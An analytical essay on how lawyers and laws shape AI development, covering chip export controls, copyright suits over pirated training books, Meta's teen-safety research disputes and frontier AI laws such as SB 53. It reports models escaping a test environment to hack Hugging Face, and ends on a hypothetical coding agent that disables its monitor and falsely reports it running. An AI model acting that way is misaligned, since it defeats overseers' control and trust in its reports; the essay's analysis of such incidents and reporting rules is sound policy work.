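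Strict limits on a valuable product also encourage smuggling, and limits on what Nvidia may design don't stop a buyer from lying about where the chips are going. In December 2025 prosecutors unsealed a case involving about $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, on the same day that President Trump announced he would allow H200 sales to China, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* (2026).

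Over-restriction is harder to measure. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned BIS that firms without specialist knowledge would "over-comply" by refusing legitimate exports. Another estimated that the rule affected tens of millions of items, including components and software. BIS denied that only a handful of experts could understand the rules, but it simplified the calculations. Commenters may have an interest in exaggerating a rule's burden, but the General Motors case suggests that some firms do restrict more than the law requires.

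BIS has also tried shifting the burden of proof. Huawei had obtained advanced chips from a contract manufacturer through shell companies, so a chip factory could no longer safely rely on what a customer told it. Under a rule from January 2025, a factory must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless the designer is on an approved list or somebody BIS trusts confirms otherwise. The November 2026 rule gave some designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. The presumption makes it harder for a customer to exploit a vague description of its chip, but an honest designer in one of the affected countries may now need a licence for a chip that has nothing to do with AI.

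## How do lawyers affect which data is used and which risks are studied?

Lawyers can shape a model before anyone designs it, by deciding which data a team may copy. They can also keep evidence of a risk out of a company's records by deciding what its researchers may study or write down. These decisions leave far less evidence than a redesigned chip or a published audit, and outsiders mostly learn about them from lawsuits. The most revealing lawsuits are two copyright cases over the books that Anthropic and Meta used for training, and a group of cases over Meta's research on teenagers.

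### Pirated books and bought books

Developers value books as training data because they are long and well edited. Shadow libraries, such as Library Genesis (LibGen), offer millions of pirated books for free. Engineers can download an entire collection, whereas licensing books requires negotiating with publishers.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, copied more than seven million pirated books, according to Publishers Weekly's *Federal judge rules AI training is fair use in Anthropic copyright case*. Judge William Alsup wrote in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in Bartz v. Anthropic that the company later became less keen on pirated training data "for legal reasons". According to the order, in February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to get "all the books in the world" with as little "legal/practice/business slog" as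 possible. Turvey briefly asked major publishers about licences, then let the talks lapse. Anthropic instead bought print books, stripped off their bindings and scanned the pages, as Ropes & Gray's *From Books to Bots* (2025) describes.

Legal worries had therefore led Anthropic to buy and scan books in bulk, which gave its engineers a new source of data. But the company kept the pirated files. In June 2025 Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The scans were also fair use, because each one only replaced a print copy that Anthropic had bought, but the company had no right to pirated copies for its central library, according to Barry Sookman's *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (2025).

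In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers at least $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. Buying the same books at $20 a copy would have cost about $9.6 million, plus scanning. Deleting the files in 2024 would not have undone the copying, so a lawyer would have had to intervene before the first download to save the company most of this money.

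Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but the talks stalled in spring 2023 and Mark Zuckerberg approved the use of unlicensed books, according to Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors' revenge*. Lawyers for the authors suing Meta later quoted an internal memo that described the approval as coming "after a prior escalation to MZ". Meta had already downloaded LibGen in October 2022. The authors argued that it used this first copy only to see whether the books made good training data, according to passages of the ruling in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025). Any advice Meta's lawyers gave in 2023 therefore concerned a dataset that the engineers had already tried.

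Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in the same week as Alsup's decision. According to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025), the main difference between the two rulings is that Alsup assessed the training, the scanning and the pirated library separately, while Chhabria treated every download as a step towards training.

| Question | Bartz v. Anthropic | Kadrey v. Meta |
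|---|---|---|
| Is training on books fair use? | Yes | Yes, on the evidence these authors brought |
| Is scanning bought books fair use? | Yes | Did not arise |
| Is downloading pirated copies fair use? | Not to build a permanent library | Yes, if the purpose is training |
| What happened to the remaining claims? | Anthropic settled | The authors are still suing over file-sharing |

Chhabria expected authors to win often in future cases if they brought better evidence that AI-written books hurt the market for theirs. Other judges don't have to follow either ruling, so a cautious lawyer will probably advise engineers to meet the stricter one. Under Alsup's reasoning, two identical files of the same novel can have different legal status if one is a scan of a bought copy and the other came from LibGen. Engineers therefore have to record where each file came from, because they can't work that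 out later from the text. Authors gain little from this distinction, since a company that buys one copy needs no licence.

Lawsuits have since focused on how companies obtained their copies. Peer-to-peer software often uploads pieces of a file to strangers while it downloads the rest. The authors' claim over Meta's use of such networks was still pending after the 2025 ruling, according to Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*. They have since added a claim that Meta knowingly contributed to other people's piracy this way, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*. In January 2026, music publishers sued Anthropic over songs they said it had downloaded by similar means.

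### Data on race and sex

Lawyers also keep out data that engineers need to detect unfairness. Engineers can't test whether a model treats groups differently without knowing who belongs to which group. For example, the company can't check whether the support assistant meets a limit on errors for non-native speakers unless it knows which customers they are, and its privacy staff may well object to asking.

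Lawyers' objection to collecting demographic data has a legal basis. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, and Article 9 bans the use of data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, health or religion unless an exception applies. Sex is not on that list, but it is still personal data. American lawyers have worried more about lawsuits. A company that records applicants' race may find it harder to prove that race played no part in its decisions, and a company that measures a disparity creates evidence against itself if it doesn't correct the problem.

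Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people working in or near algorithmic fairness for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021). The interviewees often couldn't get the demographic data they felt they needed to detect bias. Some had no access to any personal data, while others were legally required to collect demographic data to check for discrimination. This suggests that the law had much to do with whether companies measured bias, though the interviews can't show how many companies used the law as an excuse not to.

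The EU's AI Act of 2024 tried to remove this obstacle for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 10 requires their developers to examine training data for bias and lets them use sensitive data to detect and correct it where strictly necessary. A developer must first conclude that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, avoid sharing it with other companies and delete it after correcting the bias.

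The support assistant would probably not qualify for the exception, because it is not high-risk under the Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and postponing the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to take effect from August 2026.

A developer that has deleted sensitive data under the deletion rule must collect it again to catch disparities that appear only in use, as they did with pymetrics' hiring software. An exception also does not require a company outside the high-risk category to measure anything, so a lawyer who fears what a test might reveal can still advise against testing.

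### What attorney-client privilege protects

A company that wants to test itself can ask its lawyers to run the test. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. It covers ordinary employees as well as executives because companies, in the Supreme Court's words, "constantly go to lawyers to find out how to obey the law". It protects the conversation but not the underlying facts.

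Suppose an employer suspects that its CV-ranking tool is unfair to women. Its law firm hires a statistician, who reports to the firm that the impact ratio for women is 0.67. The lawyers can then tell the employer frankly that it may lose a lawsuit. The employer can fix the tool without publicly admitting the problem, or it can do nothing. Either way, the report will normally stay confidential, unlike the bias audit summary that New York's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish. A rejected applicant could calculate the ratio herself from the hiring records, but to demand them she would first have to suspect bias and sue.

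If the employer wants to show a court how carefully it tested the tool, it will generally have to disclose the privileged report. Privilege also doesn't cover a lawyer's business advice or, under the crime-fraud exception, communications that further a crime, a fraud or, in some courts, similar misconduct.

Authors have tried to use this exception in the copyright cases. In Kadrey, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson (2025) refused to apply it to a document because the authors had not argued that the alleged crime was still under way when Meta created the document. In October 2025, authors and publishers were also seeking lawyers' communications about OpenAI's deletion of a dataset of pirated books. If those communications showed that OpenAI knew it was infringing, damages could reach $150,000 a work, according to a Bloomberg Law report quoted by Kip Currier (2025).

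### Meta's research on children and teenagers

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, accused Meta of manipulating research to cover up dangers and said five other current and former employees had joined the disclosure. Savage (2025), in *Statement of Cayce Savage*, wrote that leading research on young users had convinced her that Meta was not interested in prioritising their safety. According to WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*, both described lawyers monitoring researchers, and Savage testified that managers had told her not to study what kinds of harm children were experiencing.

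Sattizahn's most specific allegation concerned an interview in Germany in which a teenage boy said that strangers had sexually propositioned him and his younger brother on Meta's headsets. According to PBS's *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2025), Sattizahn said that his supervisor ordered the recording deleted and that the final report left out the boy's account. Meta rejected the researchers' account and pointed to nearly 180 studies on social issues that it had approved for its virtual reality division since 2022. Those approvals don't establish what, if anything, lawyers removed from the research.

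Documents from another case are better evidence because researchers wrote them at the time. In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia reviewed in private four internal documents that Meta wanted to withhold. The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. In two of them, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew about teenagers' vulnerability, because government investigators could use those passages. The third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on mental health harms. The fourth concerned lawyers' advice on a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

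Williams applied the crime-fraud exception and ordered Meta to hand over the documents. She found only probable cause to believe that Meta had acted on its lawyers' advice to commit misconduct, and did not decide whether it had. Meta disagreed, saying that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

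In January 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California read the same four documents and kept them confidential. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains why. Researchers had discussed changing the wording of one study proposal but left it alone. They had changed the slides, but Meta still had the earlier versions for comparison. The judge therefore saw no destruction of evidence and ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions. Three days later a Los Angeles court also protected advice on the direction, wording and publication of research, provided that nobody destroyed or hid evidence. Washington's highest court nevertheless declined in July to overturn Williams's orders, according to *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (MLex, 2026).

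Meta's denial and the allegations could both be true. A company can keep every draft and still give its executives a softened presentation. The original slides can help a plaintiff's lawyer years later, but softening them does more harm to product design than losing the drafts would, because an executive deciding what to do about harmful content would have seen only the edited version.

The federal trial ended before a jury reached a verdict. In August 2026, Meta settled with more than 50 attorneys general, including Washington's, agreeing to pay up to $17.1 billion and change its apps for teenagers. Meta denied the allegations.

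### The chatbot rules that legal staff approved

Meta's lawyers also reviewed what its chatbots could say to children. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out acceptable chatbot behaviour for the staff and contractors who built and trained Meta's chatbots. Legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, along with the company's chief ethicist. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*.

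Meta confirmed that the document was real and removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesperson called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. If so, several departments had approved examples that broke those policies. People gave these approvals, so Meta's move to automated risk reviews doesn't explain the failure.

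Perhaps nobody read all 200 pages closely. Each department may also have answered a narrower question than the product team thought it had asked. The standards claimed to describe acceptable answers, not "ideal or even preferable" ones. A lawyer who checks them only for illegality may approve an answer that parents would reject, and the team may then take the approval to mean the answer is safe. A reviewer could prevent this by writing down what the approval covers.

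Senator Josh Hawley (2025) wrote to Zuckerberg in September about an investigation into the chatbots' harm to children. Emails that New Mexico's attorney general obtained for a separate lawsuit suggest that better legal review might not have been enough. According to the court filing described in LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions although safety staff had warned that the companions could engage in sexual interactions. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively.

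### Candour and disclosure

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents about 300,000 companies, argued for confidentiality when Meta challenged Williams's ruling. Its *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) argues that lawyers routinely warn employees not to present a guess as the company's conclusion, because an opponent can quote an engineer who casually wrote "this is negligence". Almost any good legal advice makes a company harder to sue. If judges treated such advice as misconduct, employees might stop asking lawyers about the problems they find, and lawyers couldn't advise against dangerous features they never heard about.

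That argument is strong against Williams's broad wording, which covered advice "potentially clouding" Meta's liability, but weaker as a defence of what the researchers described. Correcting an overstatement makes a study more accurate, but removing a finding because investigators might read it makes the study less useful to everyone, including the company. Candour may also depend less on privilege than the Chamber assumes. European companies still employ in-house lawyers even though EU competition investigators don't recognise privilege for them, but the companies may take their most sensitive questions to outside firms.

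Compelled disclosure has revealed a lot. The states' claims against Meta relied heavily on the company's own internal research and communications, according to the privacy group EPIC. But a cautious lawyer at another company could conclude that it is safer not to do such research, because a company that studies its product and finds harm can face a worse lawsuit than one that never looked.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over the federal trial, suggested a way to limit both problems. In her view, a lawyer's legal opinion is protected, but a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice and are not. Even where a lawyer's message is confidential, she said, a researcher could testify about the contents of report "A" before the lawyer had it changed into "A1", according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026).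 This seems the best available answer because employees can still speak frankly to lawyers and the evidence survives. It requires engineers to keep every version of a study or test result, as ordinary version-control software already does for code.

When a lawyer stops a study before it starts, there is no report, so somebody outside the legal department has to be able to ask the question anyway. The Meta settlement takes a step in this direction by creating a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online, according to Scientific American. It also gives an independent auditor access to internal documents and raw data. But *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes a researcher who expects the states to have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents probably won't see the data. Employees can also report risks, and some frontier AI laws now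 protect those who do, but they can only report a risk that somebody has noticed.

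## What have frontier AI laws changed inside AI labs?

Laws on the most advanced ("frontier") AI models have led labs to publish new documents, and they require labs to report some accidents and protect some employees who raise concerns. There is little public evidence that any lab has redesigned, delayed or withheld a model because of these laws. However, California's law took effect only in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws start in 2027. Two events at OpenAI in 2026 give the best evidence so far of how the lawyers' documents relate to the engineers' work.

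### What each law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The count includes later training, so a lab that uses 7 × 10^25 operations on a first training run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold, though neither step does alone. As with the short-lived export rule on model weights, engineers have to track the total computation used to train each model.

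A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

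The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models. Developers can show that they meet these duties by signing the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET judged that the code's safety chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

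The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) changed the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to follow California's law closely. Illinois then passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the first law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

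| | California SB 53 | EU Code, safety chapter | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | Published July 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Framework | Describes how the lab "approaches" ten topics | Must be "state-of-the-art" | Describes "in detail" how the lab "handles" the same ten topics | Same wording as California |
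| Deadline for incidents | 15 days from discovery | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Check on the lab | State reviews incident reports | AI Office receives model reports | State reviews incident reports and can write further rules | Yearly independent audit |
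| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as Meta did when Guidehouse checked its housing ads. But neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents and any other materials it reasonably needs, although the developer can require it to read them on site without taking notes or copies. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

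The auditor mainly decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework. The auditor is not required to judge whether the framework is good, but the report must assess whether the senior staff in charge have real power. This power is close to the "influence" that American bank regulators wanted model validators to have.

### Who decides what the words mean

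These laws use numbers mostly to define who must comply, how much harm counts as a catastrophe and when a report is due. The rest depends largely on terms that are open to interpretation, so a lab has to judge which capabilities "could pose" a catastrophic risk, which mitigations are adequate and when it uses a model "extensively" inside the company.

SB 53 explicitly leaves some of these judgments to the labs. A lab must publish a new report when it substantially modifies a model, and its own framework must explain how it decides which changes qualify. If a lab updates its model every two weeks, its lawyers and engineers might agree that an update is substantial if it raises the model's score on a hacking benchmark by five points. The lab would then be legally bound to that threshold.

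In Edelman's account of employment law, companies' own procedures took decades to shape what the law required. Under SB 53, a lab's framework becomes binding as soon as the lab publishes it, because violating the framework violates the law. Unlike in employment law, the legislature chose this arrangement, and the procedures are public.

The arrangement also rewards vague drafting. In November 2025, xAI's safety policy required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Anyone with the test results can tell whether xAI kept to these limits, though they may be poorly chosen, since a model that lies 45% of the time would pass. If such a limit is in a legally binding framework, releasing a model that answers 6% of the restricted questions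 is a violation.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code. The framework relies on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This approach is technically sound because one round of tests can miss abilities that users later draw out of a model, so OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound. But a holistic judgment also makes a breach very hard to prove.

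Governments could narrow the labs' freedom to decide what counts as adequate mitigation. The New York office that administers the RAISE Act can write regulations and ask for more information. California's Department of Technology will review that state's law every year and recommend which models and developers it should cover, but it isn't charged with defining adequate mitigation.

For now, labs can find more detailed wording in a template from METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR drew it mainly from the EU Code and included sample text and blanks to fill in, but said it was not necessarily METR's ideal framework. The template helps a developer that has never written a framework, but if the developer only fills in the blanks, regulators will recognise a document that has little to do with the developer's own models.

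### Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second document

Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety policies for managing severe risks from their models. Both kept those policies and wrote separate compliance frameworks for the new laws. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. Anthropic was the first major lab to set out its plans for California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI published its equivalent in May 2026, almost five months after the law took effect.

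Anthropic says its compliance framework serves SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets capability thresholds and matching safeguards, remains voluntary. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It sorts models into tiers for these risks and describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic says much of the framework grew out of practices it had followed for years under the older scaling policy.

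The OpenAI documents differ more. The table compares the new framework with the version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025.

| | Preparedness Framework (safety policy) | Frontier Governance Framework (compliance framework) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Explains how OpenAI meets SB 53 and the EU Code |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
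| Risk categories | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3, with none defined for manipulation |
| Models | No legal computing threshold | Models that the laws cover, once released and in some cases during internal use |
| Who decides | A safety group advises, executives decide, a board committee oversees | The legal department runs updates; for release decisions, the document points to the Preparedness Framework |

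OpenAI's compliance framework sets a much lower bar for harm because the lawyers based its figures on the statute, SB 53. The two definitions still differ. SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so an accident that killed five people and badly injured sixty would be large enough under the law, while OpenAI's definition mentions only deaths. This may make no difference in practice, because OpenAI's figure is an example of severe harm, not a minimum.

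Harmful manipulation is in the framework because the EU Code lists it among the risks that signatories must assess. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so the Code put a risk back into an OpenAI document. It is less clear that OpenAI's testing covers the risk again, since the company describes its work on manipulation as exploratory and prefers to watch for influence campaigns after release.

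Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published safety policies before SB 53 took effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such policies, including theirs. SB 53 lets a lab use one document as both its safety policy and its compliance framework, so none of the three had to write a second. Microsoft gave its safety policy the same name that OpenAI later gave its compliance framework, so a title doesn't reliably show which kind of document a lab has written. In the EU, xAI signed only the safety chapter of the Code in 2025. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it meets the AI Act.

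### A legal minimum, or a document nobody uses?

It can be sensible for a lab to keep its legal compliance framework separate from its voluntary safety policy. If the lab were liable for every promise in its safety policy, its lawyers would advise it to remove the ambitious ones. With two documents, it can promise regulators what it is sure to deliver and try out stricter rules in the voluntary policy, where it can correct a bad threshold without worrying about a fine. OpenAI makes a similar case for keeping two documents, and describes its Preparedness Framework as covering practices that go beyond the law.

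Splitting commitments between a compliance framework and a voluntary policy weakens one argument for SB 53. Anthropic supported the law partly because it would stop labs from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grew. The law does this for commitments in the compliance framework, but a lab can drop a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy without breaching its duty to follow the framework. The law still prohibits the lab from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, so the lab can't pretend to keep a promise it has dropped.

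The less flattering explanation is that engineers never open the compliance framework. Safety staff would test models and approve releases under the older policy, and lawyers would describe the result in the terms a regulator expects, which would be symbolic compliance or something close to it. This explanation fits the division of labour at OpenAI, where the legal department decides which updates the framework needs and an appendix to the older policy contains the rules for approving a release.

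But a compliance framework can honestly describe a process the lab already follows. A fairer test of whether the law changed anything is whether anyone at the lab does work for the compliance framework that the safety policy didn't already require. At OpenAI, loss of control is the obvious place to look, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a risk tier for any of them. The system cards, the safety reports that accompany each release, had no sections that matched the framework's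 four categories. They did rate the models under the Preparedness Framework, which put Astra at "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it complied with SB 53. It said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that a newer document explained how its practices matched specific legal requirements.

The allegation is weakest on the tier labels. OpenAI's framework commits it to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" but doesn't expressly promise to publish a model's tier. It also defines no tiers for manipulation, so there was none to assign. For cybersecurity, the description of tier 3 follows the Preparedness Framework's definition of "critical" almost word for word. A reader who knows both documents can infer Astra's tier, though OpenAI could have stated it in a sentence.

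Loss of control is a more serious matter. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish, with each new model, summaries of the risk assessments it made under its framework and their results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it should have published a summary. If it made no assessment, it seems to have departed from its framework, which describes reviewing the tiers in each category before accepting a risk. OpenAI's best reply is probably that other tests in the system cards, such as tests of deception, already assess this risk. The law lets a lab put its summaries in a system card, but its good-faith exception covers misleading statements, not a failure to follow the framework.

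The published evidence therefore supports the less flattering explanation, at least in part. When OpenAI reported on its models, it used the categories its safety staff work with and omitted loss of control, which appeared only in the lawyers' document. Staff may still have used the tiers internally. The framework commits OpenAI to recording why it considers each model's risks acceptable, so an investigator could ask for those records and check whether they mention loss of control and whether they were written before the release.

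Only California's Attorney General can sue over a violation of SB 53. If a court treated each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, which is 0.6% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company the main duties cover. By comparison, Seagate paid $300 million for violating export controls. Lawyers at a frontier lab have less to fear from SB 53's penalties than from bad publicity or a later lawsuit that cites the violation.

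### An escape that the law did not cover

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. The models then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California concluded that the incident fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, its frontier AI law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), even though people expect such a law to cover this kind of event.

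The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers only four situations:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

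A break-in that injures nobody and does limited damage does not fit the first three. Whether it fits the last is more debatable, because a model that escapes through a software flaw has evaded its controls but has not necessarily deceived anyone. Lawyers could also argue either way about an escape during a test meant to measure hacking skill. To settle this, engineers would have to reconstruct what the model did and what the test was for, and lawyers would have to decide whether that amounts to deception.

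New York and Illinois copied the same four situations, so the July incident would not have counted under their laws either. Their 72-hour deadlines would not have brought it to a regulator's attention any sooner. The EU Code's duty to report serious cybersecurity breaches looks like a better fit because it doesn't depend on anyone getting hurt.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed State Senator Scott Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed his narrower one, SB 53, a year later. Wiener told Mission Local that this was a mistake. Newsom himself had conceded that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

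*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, called in August for the state to amend it and "expand safeguards". The company had its own reasons. It had just suffered an embarrassing incident, and stricter reporting would also apply to its rivals. It also favours matching state laws as a substitute for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The case for a wider definition of reportable incidents is still strong, because if companies report only deaths and catastrophes, the state will learn little from near misses.

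### Who may speak up

OpenAI had no duty to report the July incident, so the state might learn of a similar event only from an employee. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing or silencing "covered employees" who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If a covered employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

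SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only the few employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If a lab skips a loss-of-control test, a member of the safety evaluation team who notices is covered, but an engineer who runs the training computers probably isn't, even if she saw the test fail to start. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact, still protects the engineer if she reports a violation to the authorities. But it helps her less with a danger that breaks no law, such as a model's escape that falls outside the definition of an incident.

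Illinois adopted the same definition of a covered employee. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section at all.

The internal reporting channel may matter more than the lawsuits. A large developer must let covered employees report concerns anonymously, send them monthly updates on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A safety researcher can therefore reach the board without first persuading a product manager. In the research disputes at Meta, by contrast, lawyers' advice could change the slides before executives saw them. Whether the channel works depends on whether employees trust the anonymity and directors ask questions, which outsiders cannot see.

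### Trusting the labs and verifying their claims

SB 53 may have changed little at the leading labs because it required little that was new to them. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other labs already followed. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise describes an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into ones the state can enforce. A law like this mainly affects labs that fall behind, or that would otherwise drop a practice when it became expensive.

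*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a large group of researchers, defends SB 53's approach. It argues that governments don't yet know enough to write detailed rules, but that waiting is also dangerous. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and lets public bodies check it. The report leaves several choices to California, including how much detail a framework must contain and how to sort incident reports. It also concludes that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and fuller information on serious incidents. One of the report's writers has joined Anthropic, and another now works at the state office that receives the incident reports, so its advice may carry some weight in practice.

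SB 53 relies far more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text supports this objection, because it gives the state reports but no audit and no right to inspect a lab. The allegation against OpenAI arose as the group predicted, when outsiders compared two public documents. Outsiders could not have used such a comparison to discover that a lab had never built a safeguard described in its framework.

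Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that quarterly summaries of internal risks might become a formality, filed even when nothing has changed. SB 53 is a little looser than that, since it calls for a summary of any assessment that exists, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. A lab could keep its summaries short by assessing less, which seems worse than too much paperwork. The public won't see these summaries, but starting in 2027 California must publish anonymised information each year about the incidents it reviews.

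In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed going further with a framework for national legislation. Developers would test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish the results and answer to an agency with the authority to act on them. No state has created such an agency. The closest the new state laws come to requiring a review is a filing requirement in New York and Illinois. From January 2027, a large developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement faces a fine of $1,000 a day. The statement must list the company's names, offices, major owners and contact people, but it doesn't have to include any information about the model's safety.

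## How could a safety duty be built into a lab's engineering work?

A lab can automate much of a safety duty by using software to keep logs, raise alerts and track legal deadlines. People still have to judge whether an event is serious or a model is dangerous, and rules for these judgments are hard to write in advance. Anthropic, for example, has rewritten its rule for one of these judgments four times since October 2024.

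### Reporting an incident on time

Suppose a lab uses its newest model as an internal coding agent and runs software that monitors it. The agent switches the monitor off to finish a job sooner, then writes in its status report that the monitor is still running, but nobody gets hurt as a result.

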